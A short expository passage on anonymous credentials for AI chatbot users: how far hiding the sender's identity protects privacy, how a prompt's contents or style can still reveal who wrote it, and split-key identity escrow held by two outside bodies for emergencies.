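Hiding the sender's identity works well for a person asking an embarrassing medical question that anybody could have asked. It does little for a hospital or a law firm, whose secrets are in the prompts themselves. An individual who pastes in a CV is identifiable even if 10,000 people share the same credential. A prompt may also identify its sender by mentioning a street or an employer, or through its style, as Pham and colleagues warned.

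With anonymous accounts, the provider's worst case is a prompt that describes an imminent attack, because staff can read it and refuse to help but have no name to give the police. Some credential schemes address this by attaching the user's encrypted identity to each request. Two outside bodies, such as a court and a civil-liberties group, could each hold half of the key and combine the halves only in an emergency. Users would have to trust both bodies not to combine them for anything less and to protect their halves from theft.
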